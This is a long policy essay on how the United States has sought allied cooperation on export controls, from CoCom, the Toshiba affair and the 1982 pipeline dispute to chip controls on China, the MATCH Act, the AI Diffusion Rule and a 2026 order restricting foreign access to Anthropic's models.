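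Wicken gives several reasons to doubt the largest claims. Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since the late 1960s, and Norwegian defence researchers estimated that many small improvements were halving the noise every three years. At that rate it would fall to a twentieth in about 13 years without a breakthrough. Much of the noise came from engines and pumps, which the milling machines did not affect. Soviet workers could also finish quiet propellers by hand, though slowly. The machines probably helped the shipyard make more good propellers and make them faster, which still mattered for a fleet of about 300 submarines.

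Toshiba Machine was one of several suppliers. Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Lind and Mastanduno write that Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet requests, but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. As in the export control game, holding back looked pointless once a competitor was selling.

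Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported that a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives, but only for later supplying parts and software, because the time limit for prosecuting the machine sales had passed.

Many in the US Congress wanted a harsher penalty. The Reagan administration argued that sanctions would offend Japan and that strengthening CoCom would be better, but Congress included sanctions in a trade law in August 1988. For three years, the law banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company and, with some exceptions, barred the US government from buying from their parent companies.

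Anger about the submarines was part of the reason, but Wicken also points to the American trade deficit with Japan and to a belief that rich allies were not paying their share of the common defence. Some members of Congress also argued for sanctions by accusing Toshiba itself of sending microelectronic technology to Eastern Europe. The CIA considered its evidence for this strong but not conclusive, and Toshiba and the Japanese government denied the accusation. American pressure had some effect on enforcement, as Japan revised its export control procedures in 1987.

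### The Siberian gas pipeline

In the Toshiba affair, companies broke rules their governments had accepted, whereas in the pipeline dispute of 1982, allied governments themselves rejected an American rule.

Several Western European countries were supporting a pipeline that would bring them gas from Siberia. The Reagan administration objected mainly that Moscow could threaten to cut off the gas in a crisis, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, Washington banned American firms from exporting oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 it extended the ban to those firms' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that made such equipment under American licences.

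This control was extraterritorial, meaning it applied US law to companies abroad, as the foreign direct product rule does today. The State Department had opposed the extension that February, partly because it was still trying to persuade allies to adopt similar measures, according to the CIA's *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30 1981 Sanctions* (1982).

European governments refused to comply with the ban. In August, Britain became the latest to tell its companies to ignore it and honour their Soviet contracts (Nahaylo, 1982, *Russia's economic lifeline*). Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher, usually a close partner of Reagan's, said that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". Washington lifted the sanctions in November, and the pipeline went ahead.

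In 1962, the United States asked its allies to stop selling the Soviet Union large steel pipe for an oil pipeline. West Germany made its firms cancel signed contracts, but Britain, Italy and Japan kept selling. The embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year and encouraged the Soviet Union to make more of its own pipe.

West Germany was on the front line of the Cold War and depended on American forces, so its compliance in 1962 fits Snyder's prediction that the most dependent allies will concede the most. But it was still dependent in 1982, when it resisted. One likely reason is that the main European allies resisted together, so Washington could not have punished West Germany without causing a wider quarrel inside NATO.

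### Persuasion or pressure?

Two political scientists have offered different explanations of how Washington gained its allies' cooperation. *Trade as a strategic weapon* (Mastanduno, 1988) emphasises persuasion and a shared sense of danger. In 1950, when allies were reluctant to cooperate fully, some American officials wanted to consider coercion, but the State Department successfully opposed this. The Korean War then made European governments more willing to restrict trade. In 1954, after the fighting had ended, the United States accepted shorter lists of restricted goods, and in a tacit exchange its allies improved their enforcement.

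Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, gives more weight to bargaining. She argues that a state leading a sanctions campaign must use threats or side payments to stop others from free riding, and that these work only if the others believe them. A leader becomes more credible if it accepts heavy costs itself or works through an international institution, because backing down would then damage its standing. Across her 99 cases of sanctions since 1945, costly measures coincided with more cooperation. This does not prove that the costs caused the cooperation, since a state may be more willing to accept them when its allies already agree. Martin also acknowledges that her data leave out sanctions that never happened, perhaps because no state was willing to lead.

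Her argument fits the pipeline dispute well. Washington wanted Europeans to give up valuable contracts while American farmers continued to sell grain to the Soviet Union. Members of Congress were also introducing bills to end the American measures, so allies had little reason to fear that Washington would escalate.

Martin's findings suggest that a standing committee can make commitments more credible, but Lind and Mastanduno warn against a formal new CoCom aimed at China, because it would make allies choose sides openly and some might decline to join. CoCom's own history supports both views. Its members had regular meetings and common lists but no treaty, and a treaty might have kept the more reluctant governments out.

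### From CoCom to Wassenaar

CoCom's members dissolved it in March 1994, after the collapse of the Soviet Union. In 1996 they and other states founded the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional weapons and dual-use technology and now has 42 participants. It does not name target countries, although most members had states such as Iran and North Korea in mind.

Wassenaar is weaker than CoCom because no member can block another's sale. Members agree on a common control list and exchange information about exports, but each government decides what to license. EUV machines, for instance, are on the list, but the listing does not oblige the Netherlands to withhold them from China.

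Russia's membership weakens the Wassenaar Arrangement further. Members update the control list by consensus, so Russia can block new controls on technology that its own armed forces or its partners want. CoCom's exceptions procedure, by contrast, let any one government veto a sale. According to Lind and Mastanduno, Russia has obstructed updates to the list and used Wassenaar's exchange of information to gather intelligence. China is not a member, but it benefits when the list falls behind the technology.

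### Trade with Moscow and trade with Beijing

The scarcity of alternative suppliers favours export controls at least as much now as it did in the Cold War. In the 1970s, European officials believed that the Soviet Union could nearly always find another supplier, whereas today a few firms in allied countries control the narrowest chokepoints in chipmaking.

Most of the other differences make cooperation harder. CoCom's members belonged to alliances directed against the Soviet Union. Today's suppliers disagree about how dangerous China is, and the Netherlands and Germany face no direct military threat from it. Chinese companies are also much better at absorbing foreign technology than Soviet ones were. Washington now negotiates with governments one at a time, which has let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment before all the suppliers' restrictions took effect.

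The largest difference between the Soviet bloc then and China now is trade. The Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10% of CoCom members' trade, and the members still argued about that trade for decades. According to Lind and Mastanduno, China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China can also retaliate in ways the Soviet Union could not, because it supplies most of the world's gallium, germanium and several other minerals that allied manufacturers need.

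## Do allies follow American chip controls on China?

The United States began its present controls on China's chip industry in October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. No ally had yet agreed to do the same. The Netherlands and Japan introduced narrower rules in 2023. South Korea had adopted nothing equivalent by the end of 2024, when the United States applied its own export controls to South Korean memory chips.

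### The American rules of October 2022

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security justified the controls by arguing that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens.

The rules required a licence to send China any chip above a set performance level, or equipment for making advanced chips. "Advanced" meant processors at 16 nanometres or below, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or below, and storage memory (NAND) with at least 128 layers, according to CSIS. American engineers also needed a licence to help a Chinese factory make such chips, even if the equipment contained nothing American.

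Officials would normally refuse these licences, but they promised to consider applications case by case for factories in China owned by companies from the United States or friendly countries. This mattered a great deal to South Korea's two memory makers, which both have large factories in China.

American equipment makers had lost sales that their Dutch and Japanese competitors could still make. One US official admitted to Reuters that the controls would become less effective over time if other countries did not join. The chip controls also still allowed slightly slower chips, which Nvidia designed for China and the Commerce Department judged nearly as good as the restricted ones for training AI. In October 2023, the department extended the controls to many more chips and machines.

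### The Dutch and Japanese rules of 2023

In January 2023, after a push by the Biden administration, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to impose their own controls, according to JD Supra. Both governments already had the legal powers they needed. EU law lets a member state cite public security or human rights to control goods that are not on the common EU list, and the Netherlands used this power to create a national list. Japan used its 1949 Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment.

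The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, explained her decision in a letter to the lower house of parliament, *Wapenexportbeleid* (Tweede Kamer, 2023). She would have preferred to add the machines to the Wassenaar control list, but Russia could block that. The letter set out three aims: keeping Dutch goods out of unwanted uses such as weapons, avoiding long-term strategic dependence, and preserving Dutch technological leadership, which is at least as much a commercial aim as a military one.

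Neither country's rule names China. The Dutch text, in the Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), requires a licence for every destination outside the EU. Snyder's theory predicts this kind of compliance, which gives Washington most of what it wants and provokes Beijing less. Legal habit may explain it equally well, since allied export laws grew out of Wassenaar, whose founding document rules out targeting any state. Beijing still had little doubt about the purpose. The Chinese ambassador to the Netherlands warned that China would not "just swallow this" as the Dutch moved towards the American position.

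The Dutch list includes several machines that lay down very thin films, but its most important entry is for lithography. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, so the question was which of its older machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, should need a licence. The rule sets two thresholds. One is the smallest feature that a machine can print:

smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

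Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The best DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. With an ordinary lens, which has an aperture of about 0.93, the formula gives 52 nanometres. That is above the Dutch limit of 45, so such a machine needs no licence. Immersion machines put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35 and lowers the result to 36 nanometres, below the limit.

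The rule's other threshold is for overlay, or how precisely a machine can align one pattern on top of another. The 2023 rule covered immersion machines with an overlay error of 1.5 nanometres or less. A factory without EUV machines can still make fine circuits by printing them in several passes, a technique called multi-patterning. Overlay matters because each pass has to line up with the one before.

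These thresholds left ASML with a lot to sell. The company expected the rule to cover only its NXT:2000i and later immersion machines and to have no material effect on its finances, according to Silicon Semiconductor. Dutch officials expected about 24 licence applications at first and 20 a year after that.

The allied rules were also weaker in the kinds of restriction they imposed. Kevin Wolf, a former US official in charge of export controls, told the Senate in February 2023 that the deal would not restrict Dutch or Japanese citizens from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. It also would not single out Chinese companies the way the American Entity List does, or control parts that China needs to build its own chipmaking machines. The American licence requirement was a near-ban because officials presumed they would refuse applications, but Japan did not plan to adopt that presumption.

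| | Netherlands | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| **National controls** | Listed lithography and thin-film machines from September 2023, with later additions | 23 types of chipmaking equipment from July 2023 | None equivalent to the American rules by the end of 2024 |
| **Legal authority** | National list under Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | Power to list additional goods, and a separate law protecting industrial technology |
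| **Names China?** | No | No | Not applicable |
| **Status under the December 2024 US equipment rules** | Exempt | Exempt | Not exempt |

CSIS concludes that a lack of legal authority cannot fully explain why allies did less than Washington wanted, because all three allies could have added AI chips and chipmaking machines to their export control lists. But they would have needed new laws to copy the whole American system. EU members, for example, can restrict sales to a particular company only through sanctions powers, and Japan's list of restricted buyers covers only those linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.

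### Chinese purchases before and after

The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their plans in March 2023, but Japan's controls did not take effect until July and the Dutch controls until September. Chinese firms used the delay to buy chipmaking equipment. According to a Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs data cited by CSIS, China imported $5 billion of the equipment in June and July 2023, up 72% from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, before any of the controls. Most of the equipment came from the Netherlands and Japan.

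Stockpiling is the most likely reason for such a large jump, but two months of data are not enough to distinguish it from other causes. China was also expanding its production of ordinary chips, which requires much of the same equipment.

ASML's sales to China remained high after the controls took effect, providing nearly a third of its revenue in 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). FDD Action (2026), a group that campaigns for tighter controls, says that Chinese firms have imported hundreds of older DUV machines and used multi-patterning to make advanced processors with them. If so, the 2023 thresholds were too loose to achieve their purpose, although they did require a licence to export the most precise immersion machines.

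### How American law reaches foreign goods

The US can sometimes restrict chip sales by an ally's firms without the ally passing a law. Under the foreign direct product rule, if a South Korean firm wants to sell memory chips to a company in China, the US government first looks at how the firm made them. The chips count as a product of American technology if American software or know-how went directly into them, or if the factory used machines that were products of American technology, as nearly every chip factory does.

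The South Korean firm needs an American licence if the memory is on the control list and the buyer or destination is restricted. If it sells without one, it could be fined or, worse for a chipmaker, lose access to American equipment and software.

The October 2022 rules created two versions of this test, one for advanced chips and one for supercomputers, and widened an older version that applied to 28 Chinese organisations. In December 2024, the Biden administration extended the test to foreign chipmaking machines that contain any American chip. The rule counts a chip as American if American machines helped to make it, and CSIS points out that this covers effectively every chip. All modern lithography machines need chips, so the rule applies to almost all chipmaking equipment.

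The administration exempted Japan and the Netherlands from the new equipment rules because they already had their own controls. South Korea got no exemption, but could earn one by adopting controls equivalent to the American ones. Washington was using its jurisdiction as a bargaining tool, since an ally without similar rules would have the Commerce Department, rather than its own government, licensing its firms.

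No ally has an equivalent of this rule, so allied controls are easier to avoid. When Japan tightened licensing for three groups of chipmaking chemicals bound for South Korea in 2019, Japanese firms moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, according to World Bank research cited by CSIS. This was legal, and it defeated much of the purpose of the tighter licensing.

American jurisdiction has also shaped the Dutch control list. By 2024, the United States was already restricting sales to China of some immersion machines that the 2023 Dutch rule did not cover. In September 2024, the Netherlands introduced its own licence requirement for them. Reinette Klever, the trade minister at the time, said in the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) that she had made the decision "for reasons of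 security". Computable reported that ASML called it an administrative change that would not affect revenue, because the company would now apply to the Dutch government for licences it already needed from the American one.

The Dutch have continued to add to their export control list. Some measuring and inspection equipment has needed a licence since April 2025. In November 2025, the EU added several Dutch entries to its common list, including the most precise immersion machines, so the requirement now applies in all member states. The Dutch list still covers immersion machines with an overlay error between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres, according to the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025). It also covers upgrades that make a controlled machine at least 1% faster.

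### South Korea's memory and its factories in China

South Korea has more to lose than the other two because its firms both sell to China and manufacture there. Samsung makes storage memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes working memory in Wuxi and storage memory in Dalian. These factories depend on American machines and spare parts, so the US Commerce Department can stop them from modernising.

In December 2024, the United States added high-bandwidth memory to its export control list. China's AI chip designers had been buying this memory from abroad, so it was one of the most valuable products the United States could deny them. The United States imposed the control through its foreign direct product rule, so it did not need South Korea's agreement. South Korea does use a law on industrial secrets to stop firms from taking some technologies to China, but mainly to protect the competitiveness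 of South Korean companies.

The United States at first loosened its rules for Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China, then tightened them sharply. The two firms received one-year waivers in October 2022. A year later they became "validated end users", which let them import approved American equipment indefinitely without a licence for each shipment. In August 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would end this status on 31 December and would license what the factories needed to keep running, but nothing to expand or upgrade them. Just before the deadline it approved imports for 2026, so the two firms now need permission every year.

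A dispute in late 2026 showed how this policy can conflict with other American aims. SK Hynix was considering a $45 billion investment in New York and planned to pay for part of it by increasing production at its factory in Dalian, China, for which it needed American equipment. The Commerce Department was reluctant to allow this because the equipment might increase the factory's capacity or improve its technology. *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026) argues that Washington is imposing heavy costs on the companies whose investment it wants to attract. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, used the dispute to urge South Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure.

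Lee's argument has some force, but the Commerce Department's worry is reasonable too. If relations broke down, the Chinese government could seize a bigger and better memory factory in Dalian. The policy at least gives both firms a reason to build their next factories outside China.

### The MATCH Act

Some members of Congress think persuading allies has taken too long. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would set a deadline. As introduced in April 2026, the bill would give U.S. officials 60 days to list the most important chipmaking machines and the Chinese factories of greatest concern. From the day it became law, officials would also have to press allied suppliers to block sales of those machines to all of China. They would have to press the same suppliers to stop selling almost any equipment to the listed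 factories and to stop servicing the equipment already there.

After 150 days, officials must either certify that every allied supplier has complied or apply American controls to the products of those that have not. They may extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking concrete steps to comply. They can lift the controls from an ally that later adopts its own. The law directs officials to assess what incentives might persuade allies but provides none, and it expires after five years.

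The servicing ban could matter as much as the ban on sales. Lithography machines need regular maintenance, spare parts and software from the manufacturer, so a factory that lost this support would gradually make fewer usable chips. The servicing ban would also apply to machines that Chinese firms stockpiled in 2023, which a new sales ban would not affect.

Supporters of the MATCH Act want to end the disadvantage that American equipment makers have faced since 2022. Senator Pete Ricketts, a sponsor, said in the Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* that the present arrangement "puts American companies last". The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that even allies that worry about China do not want to be the first to leave such a large market, and that a common deadline would make them all leave together. This argument is good if allies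 already agree with Washington about the danger and are only waiting for one another, but weaker if they think the controls go too far.

The Dutch government says that allies do follow American chip controls on China. Its foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", as Stanciuc reported, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). People's Daily Online is a Chinese state outlet with an obvious interest in publicising the quarrel, but Dutch ministers have made the same case elsewhere. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also objected, saying allies should agree on controls through consultation. In December the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, planned to travel to Washington to lobby against the bill.

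The MATCH Act would put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Japan's Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron could also lose business.

The MATCH Act has support in both parties, and its sponsors have tried to pass it as part of the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December 2026. That text includes the MATCH Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), an AI-written summary of press reports. Congress had not voted on the defence bill by 9 December, and the MATCH Act's final provisions may be milder than those of April. Shortly before the text was released, Democratic senator Ruben Gallego called the act too broad and suggested that it could slip to 2027, according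 to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

### American chips for China

The US government let Nvidia sell AI chips to China while asking allies to give up sales of chipmaking machines. In April 2025, the Trump administration halted exports of the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, but it allowed them again that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025, it said it would also allow exports of the H200, which is as fast as the H100 and has more memory, for a 25% share.

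Allies can reasonably ask why they should forgo sales to China when the American government is taking a cut of Nvidia's. European governments made a similar complaint about American grain sales during the pipeline dispute of 1982. Park writes that reports of disagreement within the administration over the H20 have made it less clear how serious Washington is about restricting China's access to technology. That weakens Washington's case for asking allies to hold back, because American policy may change within a year of an ally giving up sales.

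The main American defence of selling chips to China is that it keeps China dependent on American technology. According to Techkoll, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that China should be able to buy earlier generations of chips so that it continues to rely on American infrastructure. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, made much the same argument for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025.

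A chip provides a fixed amount of compute and is out of date within a few years, whereas a lithography machine can print chips for decades. A government that wants to limit China's long-term capacity could therefore sensibly sell some chips but no machines. American equipment makers also face stricter limits than their Dutch and Japanese rivals, and have given up more business as a result.

But the argument about dependence also applies to machines. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that limiting its sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. If selling H200s slows Huawei by taking its customers, selling DUV machines should slow Chinese toolmakers in the same way. Washington has accepted this reasoning from Nvidia but rejected it from ASML. That may be right, because the machines last much longer than chips, but both positions suit American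 industry. Congress could reduce the inconsistency through the defence bill, which also contains measures against selling Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China.

### Threat, pressure and profit

A shared sense of threat from China's military could explain why Japan complied, but it doesn't explain the Dutch and South Korean responses as well. The Netherlands faces no direct military threat from China, yet its rule took effect within weeks of Japan's. South Korea is far closer to China than the Netherlands is but had done less by the end of 2024, perhaps because its most urgent threat is North Korea. Dutch ministers may sincerely believe the security reasons they give. Still, they presented their chip export strategy to parliament on 1 December 2022, less than eight weeks after the American controls, which suggests that Washington had at least hurried them.

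American pressure therefore explains the timing better. The kind of pressure matters for theories of alliance. Snyder's theory predicts that the allies most dependent on American protection will adopt the strictest controls, but South Korea, which hosts tens of thousands of American troops and faces a nuclear-armed neighbour, did not. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the United States first sought controls on chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and Japan, and did not restrict high-bandwidth memory until 2024. Farrell and Newman's theory fits the South Korean case better, because Washington extended controls to South Korean memory through its legal control over technology used in the factories, without needing a concession from Seoul.

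Pressure has not been enough, however, to make allies match the American rules, which is why the MATCH Act was proposed. Commercial interest best explains how far each ally went. The Netherlands accepted controls in 2023 that ASML expected to cost it little, and in 2024 took over licensing for sales that the United States was already restricting. It now opposes a bill that could cost ASML billions. The South Korean firms had the most to lose from joining because they cannot move their factories out of China. Japan fits this explanation least well, since its equipment makers also rely heavily on Chinese customers and its government adopted controls despite their worries.

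The MATCH Act would change allies' incentives, because an ally would lose the same sales whether it adopted the controls itself or left Washington to impose them. It might even prefer to refuse, so that Beijing would blame the United States, but American officials would then decide what its companies may export. The Netherlands faced a smaller version of this choice in 2024 and chose to issue the licences itself.

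## What happens when the United States restricts its allies?

The United States mostly asks allies to give up sales when it imposes controls on China. Twice since January 2025, it has also restricted what allies could buy or use. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its final week, setting quotas on advanced chips for most of the world, including more than half of NATO's members. In June 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic, one of the leading American AI developers, to stop foreigners from using its two most capable models.

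The Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule shortly before companies had to comply with it, and lifted the order on Anthropic after 18 days. In both cases, a defence treaty with the United States did little to protect a country's access.

### Three groups of countries

By 2025, some Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries that the controls did not cover. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world but waived or eased the requirement for buyers the Bureau considered safe. The Bureau argued that exporting the most advanced models, or the chips to train them, carried some risk of theft even when the destination was an ally with strong export controls. The Biden administration also wanted to ensure that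 "the world's AI runs on American rails", according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| Group | Destinations | Advanced AI chips | Most powerful closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | The United States, Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | No licence for local companies that promise not to pass the chips on | No licence if the recipient meets security conditions |
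| **Middle** | All countries in neither of the other groups | A national quota, with exceptions for small orders and approved data centres | Licence normally refused, except for companies from the top group |
| **Bottom** | China, Russia and others under an American arms embargo, plus Macau | Licence normally refused | Licence normally refused |

The Bureau of Industry and Security placed a country in the top group if it had safeguards against diversion and its firms were likely to use AI in ways that served the security interests of the United States and its allies. A defence treaty was neither necessary nor sufficient. The Bureau's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) lists both Ireland, which is militarily neutral, and Taiwan, which has no defence treaty in force.

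The rule's list of exempt countries omits 19 of NATO's 32 members: Albania, Bulgaria, Croatia, Czechia, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia and Turkey. It also omits the Philippines, an American treaty ally. Fourteen of these NATO members are also in the EU and, with Austria, Cyprus and Malta, make up the 17 EU members that the rule restricted, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025).

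A country's role in the supply chain and in American intelligence work seems to have mattered more than its treaty for entry to the Bureau's top group. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024), published a month before the rule, described the club that supporters of tight controls had in mind, which would certainly include the Five Eyes and probably treaty allies with key roles in AI, such as Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. All of these countries are in the top group. Poland was left out, although it spent a larger share of its national income on defence in 2024 than any other NATO member.

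The rule fits poorly with the theory that states trade more freely with their allies. Poland, a NATO ally, got worse terms than neutral Ireland and the same terms as neutral Austria. The theory could still hold if Poland was more likely than Ireland to leak chips, as the Bureau's first test implies. The rule fits no better with the idea that democracies favour one another. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) points out that it put Switzerland in the same group as Saudi Arabia.

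### How many chips the quota allowed

The Bureau measured chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Each country in the middle group had a total quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027. That is enough for about 49,900 H100s, which Rhodium Group rounds to 50,000.

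Each country's three-year quota was small compared with the largest AI projects. In mid-2026, the 60 or so largest AI data centres running or under construction averaged close to 200,000 H100s each, so the quota would have filled about a quarter of one. Every country had the same quota, so Malta could import as many chips as Poland, which has more than 60 times as many people.

However, a country could import more than its initial quota in several ways. Each buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The United States could also raise a country's quota by up to 100% if its government gave security assurances, although the Bureau had not listed any such countries by February 2025.

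The largest exception was for data-centre operators that passed an American security review. By 2027, each could have installed 5.064 billion TPP in any one country, or about 320,000 H100s, without using any of the national quota. The Bureau chose that limit to keep these operators about a year behind the computing power needed to train the most advanced models. Poland could therefore have had far more than 50,000 H100s if the operators accepted American conditions. The quota mainly limited countries that wanted a lot of computing power without American supervision.

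Even the top group faced some limits. Its companies could apply for a single approval to build data centres in most of the world, but they could then put no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies with this approval had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, which would have left at most half for Britain, Japan and all the other allies.

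### Controls on models

The Diffusion Rule also created an export control on model weights, the numbers that a model learns during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model and more easily remove its safeguards. A thief can also copy the weights and send them anywhere, so officials planned to refuse most export licences.

The control covered models with private weights that were trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. It exempted models whose weights anyone can download, and private models less powerful than the best downloadable model.

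The Bureau extended the control to foreign models through a new foreign direct product rule. A French company that trained a large enough model in France, using chips made with American technology, would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a Polish company, and officials would normally have refused. American law would have divided the EU's single market by limiting which member countries could receive such a model.

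People in Poland could still have used the model over the internet. The Bureau placed no new restrictions on remote access, in which customers send requests to a model whose weights stay on the developer's computers. It reasoned that other countries could get most of the benefits of advanced AI this way without being able to steal the model.

### Why Washington dropped the rule

European governments objected to the rule as soon as it appeared. In a *Joint Statement*, EU commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič called the EU an "economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Members of the European Parliament warned about the effect on the single market. In *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Polish foreign policy institute PISM expected the rule to have little noticeable effect on Poland at first, but thought the quota could eventually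 hold back the country's development of advanced models.

American opinion was divided. Chip companies stood to lose sales, while Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) "strongly supports" the rule as a way to stop smuggling and keep the United States ahead of China, and recommends strengthening it.

In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the AI diffusion rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened American companies, and harmed relations with the many countries it had relegated to a second tier. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the department told its enforcement officers not to apply the rule and promised to formally repeal and replace it.

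Because the Diffusion Rule ended early, nobody knows whether middle-group countries would have accepted American supervision or looked for other suppliers. Winter-Levy distinguishes three strategies for sharing AI abroad: keeping it within a small club, spreading it as widely as possible, and using it as a bargaining tool. The rule combined the small club with bargaining. The Trump administration appeared to choose wide distribution when it dropped the rule, but 13 months later it restricted foreigners' access to AI more severely than Biden ever had.

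### The order of 12 June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. This ability can help defenders repair a system or attackers break into it, so Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to selected companies and agencies, in a programme called Project Glasswing. In June it released Fable 5, a version for the general public with stronger safeguards, alongside the restricted Mythos 5.

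On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter. Such a letter requires one company to get a licence for particular exports, even if the published rules would allow them without one, and the Commerce Department does not have to make it public. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department often uses these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers. It had never used one as broadly as this, which required Anthropic to get a licence to let any foreigner anywhere use Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

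"Anywhere" included the United States, because American export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. So the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic shut them down for everyone. The company said it had no feasible way to block only foreigners at short notice, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An internet address can show roughly where a customer is, but not the customer's nationality, and a business account may have users from dozens of countries. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 in the afternoon and announced the shutdown that night.

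The government did not publish its reasons. An official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*) that another company had reported a way around the models' safeguards. This worried the administration because of what the models could do in a cyberattack. Officials had asked Anthropic to pause the release, but it had not. The official said the models should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

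Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order was a misunderstanding. It said that the reported technique was narrow and had led to no known harm, and that other public models could do the same things without it. It argued that no developer could make a model impossible to misuse, so holding everyone to this standard would stop nearly all new releases. Before the launch, the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, had helped look for weaknesses in the safeguards. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

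Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the danger, and outsiders could not check the government's evidence. The order's short duration does not show how serious the danger was, because the administration may have strengthened its defences within a few weeks, as the official had predicted, or it may have concluded that the danger was smaller than it had thought.

### Legal doubts

Mayer Brown, an American law firm, questions whether the Commerce Department had the authority to issue the order. The Diffusion Rule had covered a model's weights, but the letter seemed to treat the model itself as a controlled technology. If so, the department would have to show that the model was necessary to make or use some other controlled item, and the letter named none.

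A more important question is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau advised companies that remote use of software was not an export if the software stayed where it was. Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Bureau regulate remote access. This suggests that many lawmakers think the Bureau lacks that power.

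The letter also relied on a rule against helping the military intelligence services of particular countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that worries about those services had a factual basis, but knows of no precedent for using the rule to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a court to strike down the order, and the case was still pending at the end of June.

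Under the Diffusion Rule, allies had four months to comment before companies had to comply, and their citizens could have continued to use American models over the internet. If the department's broader reading of the law is correct, it can cut off an ally's access to any American model within hours, with a letter that the ally has no right to see.

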